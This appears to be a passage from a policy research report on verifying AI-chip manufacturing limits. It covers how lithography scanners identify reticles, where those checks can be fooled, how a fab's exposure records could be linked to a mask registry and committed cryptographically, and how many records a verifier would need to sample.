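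The larger format gained much more support in September 2026, when ASML and TSMC announced an initiative to build a pilot line by 2031 for what they call 12-inch masks, apparently the same format. TSMC (2026) gives 2033 as the target for using them in advanced production. Samsung will join the initiative, according to ASML (2026). Intel has championed the larger format for more than three years, according to a separate release (ASML, 2026). Intel already uses High NA scanners in production with six-inch masks and plans to move to the larger ones. TSMC intends to start volume production with High NA in 2030, before the larger masks are ready, so a verifier would probably have to deal with both sizes for years. The announcements cover productivity and cost but not how fabs will identify the new plates.

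SEMI has been working on the carriers since 2024. Its *“6 x12 inch” Reticle Carrier and Load Port Task Force* (2024) sets out three planned standards: a conventional pod, an EUV double pod, and the load port, the opening through which a machine receives a pod. SEMI's outline for the double pod reserves a space for a radio tag on the outer pod, in addition to the baseplate features for a Data Matrix symbol. The early outlines in *Specification for Reticle SMIF Pod (RSP)* (2024) and *Specification for 6x12 Reticle Load Port* (2024) cover dimensions and handling but don't mention identification, though the final standards may contain more.

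ASML has published a specification for the larger reticle itself. According to SEMI's *Physical Interfaces & Carriers North America TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025), the task force reviewed it in June 2025 and listed points that ASML should clarify or change. One was that the "2DBC", apparently the two-dimensional bar code, was the same size as on a six-inch mask. SEMI had no active standard for the larger reticle, and the committee that might have written one lacked lithography experts.

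The work is behind schedule. The original plan was to approve the three standards by June 2025. In October 2025 the task force had agreed on the main features but was still drafting and waiting for ASML's feedback on the reticle specification (SEMI minutes, 2025). In May 2026 the parent committee had no ballots to report (SEMI, 2026). Physical development has continued. SPIE's *Photomask Technology 2025* (2025), a conference volume, includes a paper on a 6 by 12 inch EUV mask in a carrier called RSP612.

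The identity features under discussion are therefore a code on the plate and a tag on the pod, similar to those used for today's masks. Neither would show that a plate is the one in the registry, and these documents do not propose a feature that would. A verifier who wants such a feature would do best to request it before suppliers build the pilot line, while the plates, pods and readers can still be changed.

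## How the scanner checks a reticle before exposure

A modern scanner holds several reticles in an internal library, a small rack from which a robot fetches the plate for each job. The scanner has to identify each incoming plate, track its position, and later find the right one for a lot. The reticle ID in an exposure record comes from this process and may be a fresh reading of the plate, an old reading, or an ID that a technician typed.

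### What SEMI E109 covers

SEMI E109, the Specification for Reticle and Pod Management, defines how the host and a machine that handles reticles exchange instructions and reports. SEMI published it in July 2001, last made technical changes in October 2017 and reapproved it in June 2023. It applies to lithography machines, reticle inspection machines and bare-reticle stockers. According to *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, fabs that process 300 mm wafers require it on all equipment with reticles, so a verifier could expect to find it in any fab advanced enough to make AI chips.

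The standard consists mainly of state models. A state model lists the conditions something can be in, such as "ID not read", and the events that move it between them. Each change can trigger a message to the host.

The pod model covers a pod's time at the machine from arrival to departure, including the check of its ID and contents, the machine's access to it, and the lock that holds it in place. E109 adapts this model from E87, the standard for the carriers that hold wafers. The event list in Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions*, a guide to factory software, shows how E87 works. If the host has announced a carrier in advance, the machine opens a record for it with the status "ID not read". The status is "waiting for host" if the machine reads the ID of a carrier it has no record of, or if it can read the ID but its own check fails. A carrier that passes has the status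 "ID verification OK".

Three more models concern the reticle. The reticle model covers its qualification for production, particle inspections and use. The machine uses the reticle location model to report when a place inside it becomes occupied, and the reticle allocation model to report when it sets a reticle aside for a lot. Allocation comes closest to what a verifier wants to know because it connects a reticle to particular wafers, but it happens before the exposure and doesn't prove that the exposure took place.

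Kontron AIS, an automation company, says E109 treats pods, reticles and reticle locations as separate types of object. The machine's software has to connect them. A sensor in a library slot can usually detect only that a plate is there, so if the software lists a particular reticle in slot 4, the name comes from an earlier reading of the reticle's code or from a person who entered it.

The host can also be notified when a pod door opens or closes, when a port clamps or releases a pod, and when the reticle ID reader becomes available or unavailable. Alarms report errors and failures. The host may not collect all of this, because E109 builds on GEM, SEMI's general standard for communication between the host and machines, which lets the host choose the events it receives. A verifier would have to ask the fab to turn on the relevant ones. The factory network does not authenticate these messages,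 so the host's copy alone would not prove that the scanner sent them.

### From the job request to the first exposure

The sequence starts outside the scanner, when the host requests a reticle. *Method and apparatus for routing dispatching and routing reticles* (Adhikari and Goss, 2013), a patent owned by the chip maker GlobalFoundries, describes this stage. The factory software creates a transport job that specifies the reticle, automatically finds an available pod, and adds the pod's ID to the job. The host then has the ID of the incoming pod and can reserve a port for it on the scanner.

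When the pod arrives, by overhead vehicle or by hand, the port clamps it and reads its tag. If the host sent the pod's ID in advance, the scanner can check the tag against it. Otherwise, the scanner sends the tag's ID to the host and waits for a decision. The scanner or the host also checks the slot map, a list of which slots in the pod contain a reticle. The map for a single-reticle pod has one entry. A pod with the right tag would pass both checks even if it held the wrong reticle.

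The port then opens the pod and a robot takes out the reticle. The clearest public accounts of what happens next come from university clean rooms and old manuals. RIT SMFL's ASML stepper reads the bar code as the reticle leaves its carrier. *Reticle Handbook* (McElman, 1990), a manual for GCA's steppers, describes a reader beside the turntable that carries the reticle. The reader shines infrared light on the code, detects the signal, and checks that the reticle is the one the job specifies. On a machine that follows E109, the host can also verify the reticle ID. The robot then puts the reticle in the internal library or takes it straight to the exposure position.

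A scanner can get the reticle ID for a lot from a stored job file instead of directly from the host. At RIT SMFL, users enter a name for the batch, the name of a job file stored on the stepper, and the layer they want to print. The job file contains the reticle IDs and can cover up to 30 layers, according to RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020). If a production fab works the same way, a verifier would need every past version of the job files, because the host could send the same instruction on two days and get two different reticles if somebody edited the file in between.

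The scanner searches its library for the job's reticle ID. If it finds the ID, it allocates the reticle to the lot, and the robot carries the reticle to the reticle stage, the table that holds it during exposure.

The scanner next aligns the reticle. RIT SMFL's stepper first positions the plate roughly on the reticle table, using two marks near the plate's corners, 135.5 mm apart. It then lines up two other marks, 139 mm apart, with reference marks on the wafer table. After also aligning the wafer, it makes the first exposure.

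Alignment can reveal a badly placed reticle, or one made for another type of machine, but it cannot identify the circuit pattern. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines* explain that mask suppliers have a template for the clean room's ASML machine and insert the customer's pattern into it. The alignment marks are therefore in the same places on every plate. On GCA's steppers, a detector voltage of 0.65 volts or less meant the reticle was in position, and any plate with alignment windows in the right places could produce that result.

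In an automated fab, the scanner and the host divide the work roughly as follows:

| Step | Scanner | Host | Events available to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Detects and clamps the pod | Chooses the reticle, pod and port | Port reservation, clamping |
| Pod check | Reads the tag and slot map | Approves or rejects a pod that the scanner cannot verify | Result of the pod check |
| Transfer to the library | Moves the plate and reads its code | Verifies the reticle ID | Door opening, new reticle location |
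| Start of the job | Finds the reticle in its library | Chooses the lot and the job | Allocation to the lot |
| Alignment and exposure | Decides whether the marks are in position | Waits for the result | Reticle use, alarms |

The scanner can refuse a job if it cannot find the reticle, but it has no independent information about which reticle a lot should get. If the host or the job file names an unregistered reticle and that reticle is in the library, all the checks in the table will pass, because they test whether the fab used the reticle it meant to use, not whether it was permitted to use it.

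### Missing and mismatched IDs

Funk (1999), in *Reticle library apparatus and method*, a patent application from Hewlett-Packard, describes older steppers that could depend entirely on a technician to identify the reticle in each slot. Mistakes led to exposures with the wrong reticle, and the fab then had to rework or scrap the wafers. Funk puts bar code readers on the inside of the stepper's doors, one for each slot in use. The readers scan the labels on the reticle boxes each time the stepper prepares for a new lot, and if they can't find the right box, the stepper can stop and sound an alarm. The readers can't confirm which reticle is inside a box, because they scan only its label.

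When a job on UCSB Nanofab's machine names a reticle the machine can't find, the job stops with the message "Reticle Not Present". The lab's *ASML 5500*, a page on recovering from this error, covers the case where the user mistyped the reticle's ID in the job. The user aborts the batch, has the machine remove the wafer, and corrects the job. The page suggests copying the ID from the machine's list of reticles.

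This is a sensible way to fix a typing error, and the plate doesn't need to be read again because the user only changes the job to match the list. A verifier would see an aborted batch followed by one that names a different reticle. Most such pairs would have an innocent explanation, but it would be worth checking whether the second ID was the one the lot's route called for.

If a plate has no bar code, someone has to type in its ID when loading it, and RIT tells users to type the ID into the job as well. The stepper then compares two strings that the same person may have typed, and they will match even if the wrong plate is in the slot. A verifier should treat such a match as the fab's statement about which plate it loaded, not as a check of the plate itself.

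Nakahara and colleagues' Nikon design compares the code on the case, the code on the reticle and the technician's entry. If the machine can't read the label on a case, it records the error, goes on to the next case, and later displays the error so that the technician can type in the missing information. The machine sends the reticle's code to the host as soon as it reads it, before comparing it with anything. If a technician then corrects the data at the machine, the host could still have the original reading, if the fab keeps it.

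The design also accepts partial matches. In one example, the technician registers the title "TEST-EXP. AA 1505G9-AA". The case bears only the first part and the reticle only the second, and the machine accepts both. In another variant, if the codes on the reticle and case differ, the software automatically gives priority to the reticle's code so that nobody has to look at the plate. These are reasonable ways to keep production moving, but a record of a successful match is hard to interpret without the original strings and the rule the machine applied.

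Some machines can also go ahead without a reading. E87 has a setting called BypassReadID for when the carrier ID reader is out of service. Depending on the setting, the machine either accepts the ID the host announced or waits for the host to decide. Fabs have good reason to want this option, since a broken bar code reader could otherwise stop a very expensive machine. A verifier should ask whether each scanner has a similar setting for reticle codes, and whether the log records any change to it. The verifier could also check the E109 messages about the reader's availability. If the scanner reported a freshly read ID while its reader was unavailable, one of the two entries would have to be wrong.

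### Reading the code in an EUV scanner

Air absorbs EUV light, so an EUV scanner has to expose wafers in a vacuum. The reticle, still in its inner pod, enters through a load-lock, a small chamber with a door on each side and a pump that removes the air. *EUVL mask dual pods to be used for mask shipping and handling* (Gomei, Ota and colleagues, 2007) proposes a design in which the upper cover comes off just before the reticle goes onto its stage. A reader in the vacuum would therefore have to read the reticle through the window in the pod's baseplate or after the reticle left the pod.

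ASML's early patents describe several positions for the reader. *System for using a two part cover for protecting a reticle* (del Puerto, Loopstra and colleagues, 2005) describes a machine divided into a zone of filtered air, a zone of clean gas at about the same pressure, and a vacuum zone. A station in the filtered air can read a mark or an electronic tag on the reticle's box. Another station, in either the clean gas or the vacuum, can read the mark on the reticle. The patent lists these stations as options, so a machine could follow the general design with a reader only for the box.

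A slightly earlier application, *Lithography tool having a vacuum reticle library coupled to a vacuum chamber* (del Puerto and Eurlings, 2004), describes in more detail what happens after the reading. The design is meant to save time when a wafer needs exposures from two or more reticles in turn. If each reticle had to come in from the air just before use, the machine would spend a long time pumping, so the design keeps several reticles in a library under vacuum. One drawing shows a rack for six.

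A bar code reader or camera identifies each reticle in the load-lock or in a processing station next to the main vacuum chamber. The processing station can also inspect the reticle, clean it, measure its thickness and align it roughly. The machine stores the results together with the reticle's position in the library. When a job calls for that reticle, the controller looks up the position and sends the robot there.

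These documents date from before ASML sold EUV scanners for volume production, and the machines it built may differ from the designs described. A verifier would need ASML to confirm where the reader is on each model, whether it reads the plate or only the pod, and when.

Because the reticle is in a vacuum inside the scanner, an inspector can't hold a portable reader up to it and has to rely on the scanner's reader or ask the fab to unload the reticle. Unloading interrupts production, which limits how often an inspector could ask for it. But nobody can swap reticles by hand inside the machine without first letting air into the chamber, which should show up in the scanner's pressure readings.

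### How long a reading lasts

The machines described here read the code when they load or fetch a reticle, not for each exposure. The 2,250 exposures of a full lot therefore depend on at most one reading.

The position of the code reader determines whether the machine reads the reticle again for each lot. In Nakahara and colleagues' design, the code reader is on the path from the library to the stage, so the machine reads the code every time it fetches the reticle. GCA's steppers read it whenever they took a reticle out of the cassette. In the EUV design with a vacuum library, the first reading can come before storage, and the robot later finds the reticle by its recorded position. If such a scanner fetched a reticle from its library 20 times, once for each of 20 full lots, a single reading could be the only direct evidence of which reticle was used for 45,000 exposures. Some reticles stay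 in a machine much longer, such as one with alignment marks that UCSB Nanofab keeps permanently installed.

After the scanner reads a reticle's ID, it relies on its record of where the reticle has been to identify it. This record is normally accurate because a robot makes nearly all the moves. But an engineer could take two reticles out of the library during a repair and put each back in the other's slot. If the scanner does not read them again, both IDs will still be on its list, so both jobs will run, each with the other's reticle. The fab's wafer tests would probably reveal an accidental swap, but might not reveal a deliberate one.

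A verifier could therefore accept a reading only while the reticle's location history has no gaps. Any manual access to the library, or a restart that cleared the machine's memory, would require a new reading before the next exposure. E109's location and door events provide some of the information needed, and Nakahara and colleagues suggest sending the state of the machine's front door to the host.

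It would be better to read the code before every lot, and with the vacuum library this may take little extra time. In the exchange that del Puerto and Eurlings describe, the robot takes the new reticle from the library to the processing station for rough alignment, then uses its two hands to swap it with the old one on the stage. Since the reticle already stops at the processing station, a reader there could scan it without an additional trip. This would give the verifier the one reading it needs per pass.

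### Corrections for individual reticles

The fab has a further reason to want correct IDs, because each plate has its own small manufacturing errors. The pattern may be slightly too large, rotated by a tiny angle or a little off-centre. Each of these errors moves the printed layer relative to the layers below it. For a point at a distance *x* across and *y* up from the centre of the field, the displacement is approximately:

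Δx = *a* + *mx* − *ry*

Δy = *b* + *my* + *rx*

Here *a* and *b* are the shifts in the two directions, *m* is the magnification error and *r* is the rotation in radians. If the pattern is too large by one part in a million, a point at the side of a full field, 13 mm from the centre, moves outwards by 13 nanometres. Advanced chips can tolerate errors of only a few nanometres between critical layers.

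Rogoff, Hong and colleagues (1994), in *Reticle specific compensations to meet production overlay requirements for 64 MB*, used the bar code to correct these errors. They built a database of corrections for each reticle, based on either the mask maker's data or the fab's own measurements. Whenever a reticle went into a stepper, the machine read its code and automatically applied that reticle's corrections to the production batch. Any stepper could use the database, so the fab did not have to work out the corrections again for each machine.

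When a scanner selects corrections by mask ID, a wrong ID can cause printing errors even if the circuit pattern is correct. Two copies of the same mask have the same pattern but different errors. If they share an ID, the scanner will apply the same corrections to both, and at least one of them may print out of place. The fab therefore benefits from giving each copy its own ID, which a registry would also need.

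The incentive is weaker against deception. An operator who used a secret reticle under a registered ID would also want its layers to line up, but could measure the secret plate and change the corrections in the database. The corrections work as long as they suit the plate on the stage, even if the ID is false. The verifier could ask for the history of changes to the corrections, since a sudden change for one ID may mean that the plate is different.

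### Several images on one plate

Even a correct reticle ID may not be enough to determine what the scanner printed, because one plate can carry several images. Movable blades in the light path control which of them reaches the wafer. McElman describes four blades that form a rectangular opening and block the light outside it. On GCA's steppers, each side of the opening could measure 10 to 100 mm at reticle scale, and the blades could reach any position within three seconds, accurate to 0.25 mm.

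UCSB Nanofab asks its users to put a strip of chromium between neighbouring images to leave room for the edges of the blades. The strip is 1 mm wide at wafer scale, or 4 mm on the plate.

In RIT's job files, an image consists mainly of a name, a reticle ID, a size and, if necessary, a shift from the centre of the plate. The stepper calculates the blade positions from the size. Users can put several layers of a chip on one plate and select each layer with a different shift. This saves money for a university that makes a few wafers at a time. A high-volume fab would usually prefer to fill the whole field with copies of one layer because that takes fewer exposures per wafer.

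The job also determines where each image goes on the wafer. One layer can include more than one image, and a user can replace an image with another at selected positions. RIT warns that a job may expose several images by default, depending on how the user set it up, and tells users to check each one. A pass with a single reticle could therefore print two different patterns on the same wafer, and a record that gave only the reticle ID would not show whether it had printed one or two.

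The risk for an AI agreement depends partly on the size of the chip. An H100 takes up nearly the whole field, so a plate with one full image has no room for another. But two images of 26 by 16 mm fit on one plate with 1 mm between them, and each could hold a chip of up to 416 square millimetres. One image might be a wiring layer for a chip that the fab may make freely, and the other the same layer for a version that the agreement limits. Both could be registered under the same ID because they are on the same plate. Counting passes for each reticle would then show how often the fab used the plate, but not how many chips of each version it made.

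The exposure record has to identify the image as well as the reticle. The image's name is not enough, because whoever writes the job chooses it, and another job could use the same name for a different part of the plate. The record should also give the image's size and shift, or the blade positions, and the wafer fields where the scanner printed it. With those figures, a verifier could mark the exposed rectangle on the registered pattern and see what was inside it.

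## Linking each exposure to a registry entry

If everyone keeps honest records, a computer can link exposures to registered masks by comparing the mask registry with the fab's pass records, provided both contain the right fields.

Some fabs may already collect most of the data needed to link each exposure to a registry entry. *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent owned by the chip maker AMD, describes a database that tracks each reticle from its design to the wafers it prints. Whenever a scanner uses a reticle, the factory software sends the database the IDs of the reticle, scanner and wafer, along with some exposure settings. Engineers can then work out whether a fault on a wafer came from the reticle or the process.

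### The registry entry

A registry entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reticle ID | K7Q2M9 | Finds the entry |
| Mask shop and date | Shop 3, 14 May | Allows a comparison with the shop's own records |
| Hash of the pattern data | A 256-bit number | Fixes which pattern the plate should carry |
| Chip, layer and image | Chip A, layer 41, one image of 26 by 33 mm | Shows what the plate prints |
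| Fields per wafer | 80 | Allows a check on the number of exposures |
| Permitted fab | Fab 2 | Limits where the plate may be used |
| Status | Active since 2 June | Excludes plates in repair or out of service |

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Haskins and Xia's database stores the name of the pattern file, but someone could replace the file and keep the name. A hash in the registry would reveal the replacement. The owner could also keep the design private until an inspector needs to compare it with a plate. The owner would then supply the file, and the inspector could calculate its hash and check it against the registry.

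The registry has to specify which file to hash, because a pattern is converted through several files before it reaches the plate. The designers' layout comes first. Software then distorts the shapes to compensate for the scanner's optics, and another program breaks the result into simple pieces for the mask writer. The last file is closest to what is on the plate, but the first is easier to recognise as a particular chip. A registry could store the hashes of both, along with the software versions and settings used to convert one into the other. AMD's database already includes many of these details. The verifier could then repeat the conversion for a sample of designs and confirm that the first file produces the last.

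Most of this information should come from the mask shop, which knows what it wrote before the fab receives the plate. The chip maker Freescale Semiconductor set a good precedent for collecting it automatically. In 2005 it began a project to gather data on every photomask that its approved suppliers worldwide shipped to its fabs. The data came from certificates of conformance, in which a mask maker reports its measurements of a finished plate. The finished system collected more than 30 quality measures per photomask, calculated others, checked them all against Freescale's limits, and emailed the engineers responsible if a value failed.

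Freescale's system shows that separate companies can supply data on every plate in a form that software can check. A registry would need different data, because quality measurements do not identify a pattern. The certificates that Haskins and Xia describe are closer to what a registry would need, because they include the bar code's text and the site that made the plate. The mask shop would have to add the hash and send the entry straight to the registry, so that the fab's operator could not change it on the way. Another effort from the time, described in *Technical summary for the Foundry Data eXchange system* (Braun, Krupka and colleagues, 2005), was a common platform for handling chip data that would prepare the way for sending design data electronically to foundries, the companies that make chips for others.

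The registry would be fairly small. TSMC made 12,682 products in 2025. If each had its own set of 30 to 80 masks, the registry would need between 380,000 and about a million entries, plus any spare copies.

### The pass record

The fab's record of a matching pass might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Scanner | Scanner 17 |
| Start and end | 9 June, 03:12 to 03:19 |
| Lot and wafers | Lot 5582, wafers 1 to 25 |
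| Reticle ID | K7Q2M9 |
| Source of the ID | Scanned from the plate at 03:05 |
| Image | 26 by 33 mm, centred on the plate |
| Number of fields | 2,000 |
| Purpose | Production |

The scanner can supply much of this through the E109 standard, and SEMI has a related standard, E90, for tracking wafers. The host has to add the lot's purpose and its route. The list of wafers is worth keeping because fabs sometimes split or merge lots, and wafer IDs stay the same when the lot number changes.

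### The matching rule

A pass matches the registry if it meets all these conditions:

- The reticle ID has exactly one entry that was valid at the time.
- The plate was active, and the registry permitted its use in this fab.
- The exposed area lies inside the registered image, and the image belongs to the chip and layer that the lot's route calls for.
- The number of fields equals the number of wafers times the registered fields per wafer.
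- No other scanner used the same reticle ID at the same time.

The example passes, since 25 wafers with 80 fields each make 2,000 fields. The condition on the chip and layer matters because an agreement might permit one chip in unlimited numbers and cap another that shares its transistor layers. A lot could then start as the first chip and finish as the second, using only registered masks. Checking every pass against the lot's route would reveal the change, and the verifier could count the lot towards the cap.

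The expected field count must allow for fields smaller than full size. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes how the company Cerebras makes one AI chip of about 46,000 square millimetres from most of a wafer. The scanner repeats a 525 square millimetre pattern across the wafer, and a second reticle, offset from the first, prints the wiring that joins the copies. The registry would have to list both reticles and the expected number of fields for each. A rule that assumed full-size fields would reject all such wafers, even though a verifier would want to count them.

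### Legitimate exceptions

Plates wear out or get damaged, and a busy layer may need several copies. Haskins and Xia note that more than one reticle can pattern the same layer. The rule should therefore accept any active plate registered for that layer. A copy made from the same pattern file has the same hash, so the registry can add it as soon as the mask shop reports it. A corrected mask has a new hash even if the designers moved only one wire, and somebody has to confirm that the chip is still permitted.

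Fabs also expose wafers that will never become chips. Engineers use them to check a scanner's focus and alignment, often with special test reticles, which need their own registry entries. A fab may also expose one or two wafers of a production lot first, measure the result and adjust the settings for the rest. The lot then has two records for one layer, but the wafer IDs can show which wafers each record covers. A test with a product reticle is harder to classify, because the wafer could still become chips. The verifier should count the wafer as production unless there is evidence that the fab scrapped it.

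Rework also produces extra passes. If the fab finds a fault in a wafer's light-sensitive coating before etching the pattern, it can strip the coating and repeat the exposure. A reworked lot has two passes for the layer but yields only one lot of chips. The record of the second pass should refer to the first pass and to the stripping step between them. Otherwise, a verifier who estimates output from the number of passes will overestimate it.

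A fab might also give a scrapped reticle's ID to its replacement to avoid editing the job files. Old and new records then show the same ID for different plates. Start and end dates for each plate in the registry can be used to tell which plate a past record refers to, and giving every plate its own ID would prevent the problem in future records.

Some events will fit none of these categories. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes warhead-tracking records that include a flag for exceptional events and a field for the reason. For example, if a blizzard delays a train and the journey takes longer than the treaty allows, the country moving the warhead flags the record and explains the delay. The other country can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. A fab could use the same procedure when a scanner fails to read a reticle's code. The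 verifier should examine every flagged record, because otherwise a fab could easily avoid the matching rule by flagging records.

### How many passes there are

The fab imagined earlier started 20,000 wafers a month, but a verifier would also have to handle much larger ones. TSMC defines a "Giga" fab as one that can make more than 100,000 wafers a month. Its six Giga fabs had a combined capacity of over 13 million wafers in 2025, an average of about 180,000 a month each, though this includes many older processes. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that TSMC's new 2-nanometre process would reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of its first year, spread over several plants. A single fab making 100,000 advanced wafers a month is therefore a demanding test case for a verifier.

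Eighty masks is a reasonable figure for such a process. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives 81 for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, published a separate estimate of about 75, or more than 100 without EUV. The balance between the two kinds of scanner varies. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, TSMC's first 3-nanometre process had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nanometres.

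The number of fields is less certain. A wafer has about 82 times the area of a full field, but partial fields at the edge can add to the count. Nikon's *Semiconductor Systems* quotes the speed of most of its scanners at 96 exposures per wafer, and of one model at 76. With 80 fields per wafer, the calculation is:

100,000 wafers ÷ 25 wafers per lot = 4,000 lots a month

4,000 lots × 80 masks = 320,000 passes a month

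320,000 passes × 25 wafers × 80 fields = 640 million exposures a month

At 96 fields per wafer, the fab would make 768 million exposures a month, but still in 320,000 passes. Rework and tests would add some more. The fab would complete about 10,700 passes a day, or one every eight seconds. If each record were 500 bytes, a month of records would fill 160 megabytes, which a laptop could store and compare with the registry.

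### Committing to the records

The obstacle is secrecy, because a complete set of pass records would show how many wafers each customer had ordered and which products were selling. TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, and many of them compete with one another. The operator would prefer to reveal only a few records, but the verifier needs to know that nobody has altered those records since the exposure.

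A cryptographic commitment can satisfy both. The operator calculates a hash of the day's records and publishes it, but keeps the records private. The verifier later chooses some records to see. If the operator has changed any of them, they will no longer match the published hash.

The daily hashes can also form a chain, with each one calculated from the new records and the previous hash. Suppose the fab makes only one pass a day and records the serial number of the reticle. For a toy hash function, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the serial number and keep the last three digits. Starting from 500, the first hash is:

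37 × 500 + 214 = 18,714, which gives 714

The next two days follow in the same way. The last column shows what happens if the operator later changes the first day's reticle from 214 to 219:

| Day | Reticle | Published hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 714 | 719 |
| 2 | 580 | 998 | 183 |
| 3 | 333 | 259 | 104 |

Changing one record affects every later hash, so a verifier who has kept only the hash for day 3 can detect a change to day 1 or a missing day. This toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so anyone could work out a false record that gives the right one. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results.

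Unlike an outsider, the operator can try to prepare two versions of a record in advance that have the same hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, explain that finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a hash of *n* bits. For SHA-256 this is 2¹²⁸, far beyond any computer. Researchers did find a pair for the older SHA-1 function, but experts had expected this for years, long enough to switch to a better one. Perry's design calculates every hash with both SHA-256 and a Russian function, because the United States and Russia do not trust each other's standards. The combination remains secure as long as either function does. Rival chip-making countries could combine their own functions in the same way.

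### Opening one record at a time

Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree so that the operator can prove one record without revealing the whole day's records, as a single hash of them all would require. The operator hashes each record separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains to go into the daily chain. To prove that a record was in the tree, the operator reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recalculates the path to the top. A tree for 10,700 records has 14 levels, so the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256, and reveals nothing about the other records.

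The operator has to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, because a fab has a limited number of scanners, lots and reticles, a competitor could try likely combinations until one produced the same hash. Perry also hides each field separately, so a fab using this method could reveal a pass's reticle ID and image while keeping the lot number and exposure settings private.

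Philippe and colleagues developed their method for North Korea, which might want to commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets. Each commitment also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that the commitment was created after they sent the number. In a fab, the verifier could send a new number every morning, so the operator could not prepare the day's hash in advance. Once the operator published the hash in the evening, any records changed after that would no longer match it.

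Daily publication still leaves up to a day to change the records. Perry's system commits to each event as it happens. Each commitment takes about 0.16 seconds, so a fab with one pass every eight seconds could do this too. Storage is not a problem either. Perry calculates that at 10,000 updates a day, almost the same rate as in the illustrative fab, the verifier would have to store about 22 gigabytes over 30 years.

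The operator could prove that every pass matched without revealing any of them. Perry uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that hidden data follow an agreed rule. Each proof took about 37 minutes to generate on a rented server, including preparation, but only a fraction of a second to check. If a proof of the matching rule took as long, the fab would need about 280 such servers running around the clock, which a large chip maker could afford. Perry also notes that hash functions designed for these proofs require less than a hundredth as many operations as SHA-256. With these proofs, the verifier would need samples only to check whether the records were true.

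None of these methods can establish that an entry was true when it was made. A commitment only prevents later editing. If the operator exposes a lot with an unregistered reticle and records a registered ID, the hash will still be valid and the zero-knowledge proof will still succeed. Perry acknowledges that verification depends on accurate data, and argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead inventories accurate, since errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons. A fab has similar reasons to know where its reticles are, but it could keep a correct private record and publish a false one. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check whether a committed declaration is correct.

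### How many records to sample

Inspecting the plate behind every pass would be impractical, so the verifier has to choose passes at random. It must choose after the operator has published the hash. If the operator worries that the verifier will pick records to spy on a particular customer, the two can choose jointly. Each commits to a random number by publishing that number's hash. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the records, so neither side controls the result.

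Suppose the operator makes 1,000 secret wafers in a month and records registered reticle IDs for all their passes. These wafers fill 40 lots, which need 3,200 passes, or 1% of the total. If *f* is the share of false entries, the chance that one random draw misses them is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a probability *p* of drawing at least one false entry, the verifier needs:

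*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Rounded up, this gives 299 samples for a 95% chance, which is less than 0.1% of the month's passes. For a 99% chance, the verifier would need 459 samples.

A thousand wafers hold about 60,000 dies (individual pieces of silicon) of H100 size, at roughly 60 per wafer, or 30,000 working ones if half fail. According to Lockwood, Nvidia's more recent Blackwell and Rubin processors each combine two dies of about the maximum size, so 30,000 dies would be enough for 15,000 processors. SemiAnalysis describes a variant, Rubin CPX, that uses only one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The hidden production would be a tiny share of that, but enough to fill a data centre larger than the size at which they consider satellite detection reliable.

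Smaller violations are much harder to find:

| Hidden production in a month | False passes | Share of all passes | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lots, all 80 masks unregistered | 3,200 | 1% | 299 |
| 40 lots, five masks unregistered | 200 | 0.0625% | 4,792 |
| One lot, all 80 masks unregistered | 80 | 0.025% | 11,982 |

The second row, a secret variant that differs from a permitted chip in only a few wiring layers, is the most worrying for a verifier because it yields as many chips as the first but requires 16 times as many samples. If the verifier drew whole lots instead of single passes, 299 lots would be enough even with only five unregistered masks, because 40 of the 4,000 lots would contain a false entry. But the verifier would have to check all 80 passes of each lot, almost 24,000 passes, although many would involve the same plates.

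Spreading the production out does not help the operator much. If the 1,000 wafers took a year instead of a month, the false share would fall to a twelfth of 1%, and the verifier would need about 3,600 samples, which is still 300 a month. The chance of drawing a false entry depends mainly on the number of false passes and the proportion of passes the verifier samples, so steady sampling would eventually be likely to catch a slow violation. But the operator would have more chips by then, and an agreement might require a quicker result.

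These figures give only the chance of drawing a false entry. A false entry that lists a registered ID looks normal, so the verifier also has to check the plate to recognise it. If that check catches a false entry only half the time, the first case needs 598 samples instead of 299.

Sampling can find false entries but never missing ones, so if the operator exposes a wafer lot without recording it, the verifier will not find the omission even by opening all 320,000 entries. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an early inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes involved ended or came to light before they produced a weapon.

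The commitment can make it riskier to leave out a pass. In Philippe and colleagues' scheme, North Korea would commit to an answer for each of 151,200 points on a map, including those with no nuclear site. A fab with 100 scanners could commit to what each one was doing in every minute, which would take 144,000 entries a day. To hide a pass, the operator would have to record a working scanner as idle. A verifier with independent evidence that the scanner was running could ask for that minute's entry and show that it was false.

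## False entries in the digital records

Once the hash of a pass record is published, an operator can't change the record undetected, so any falsification has to happen earlier. It could happen when the scanner reads a code or accepts a typed ID, when the scanner's software builds a message, when the network carries that message to the host, or when the host writes an entry in a database. Chip makers have worried a good deal about the network because outsiders could attack it, but an operator would have easier options than tampering with the network.

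### How a scanner reports to the host

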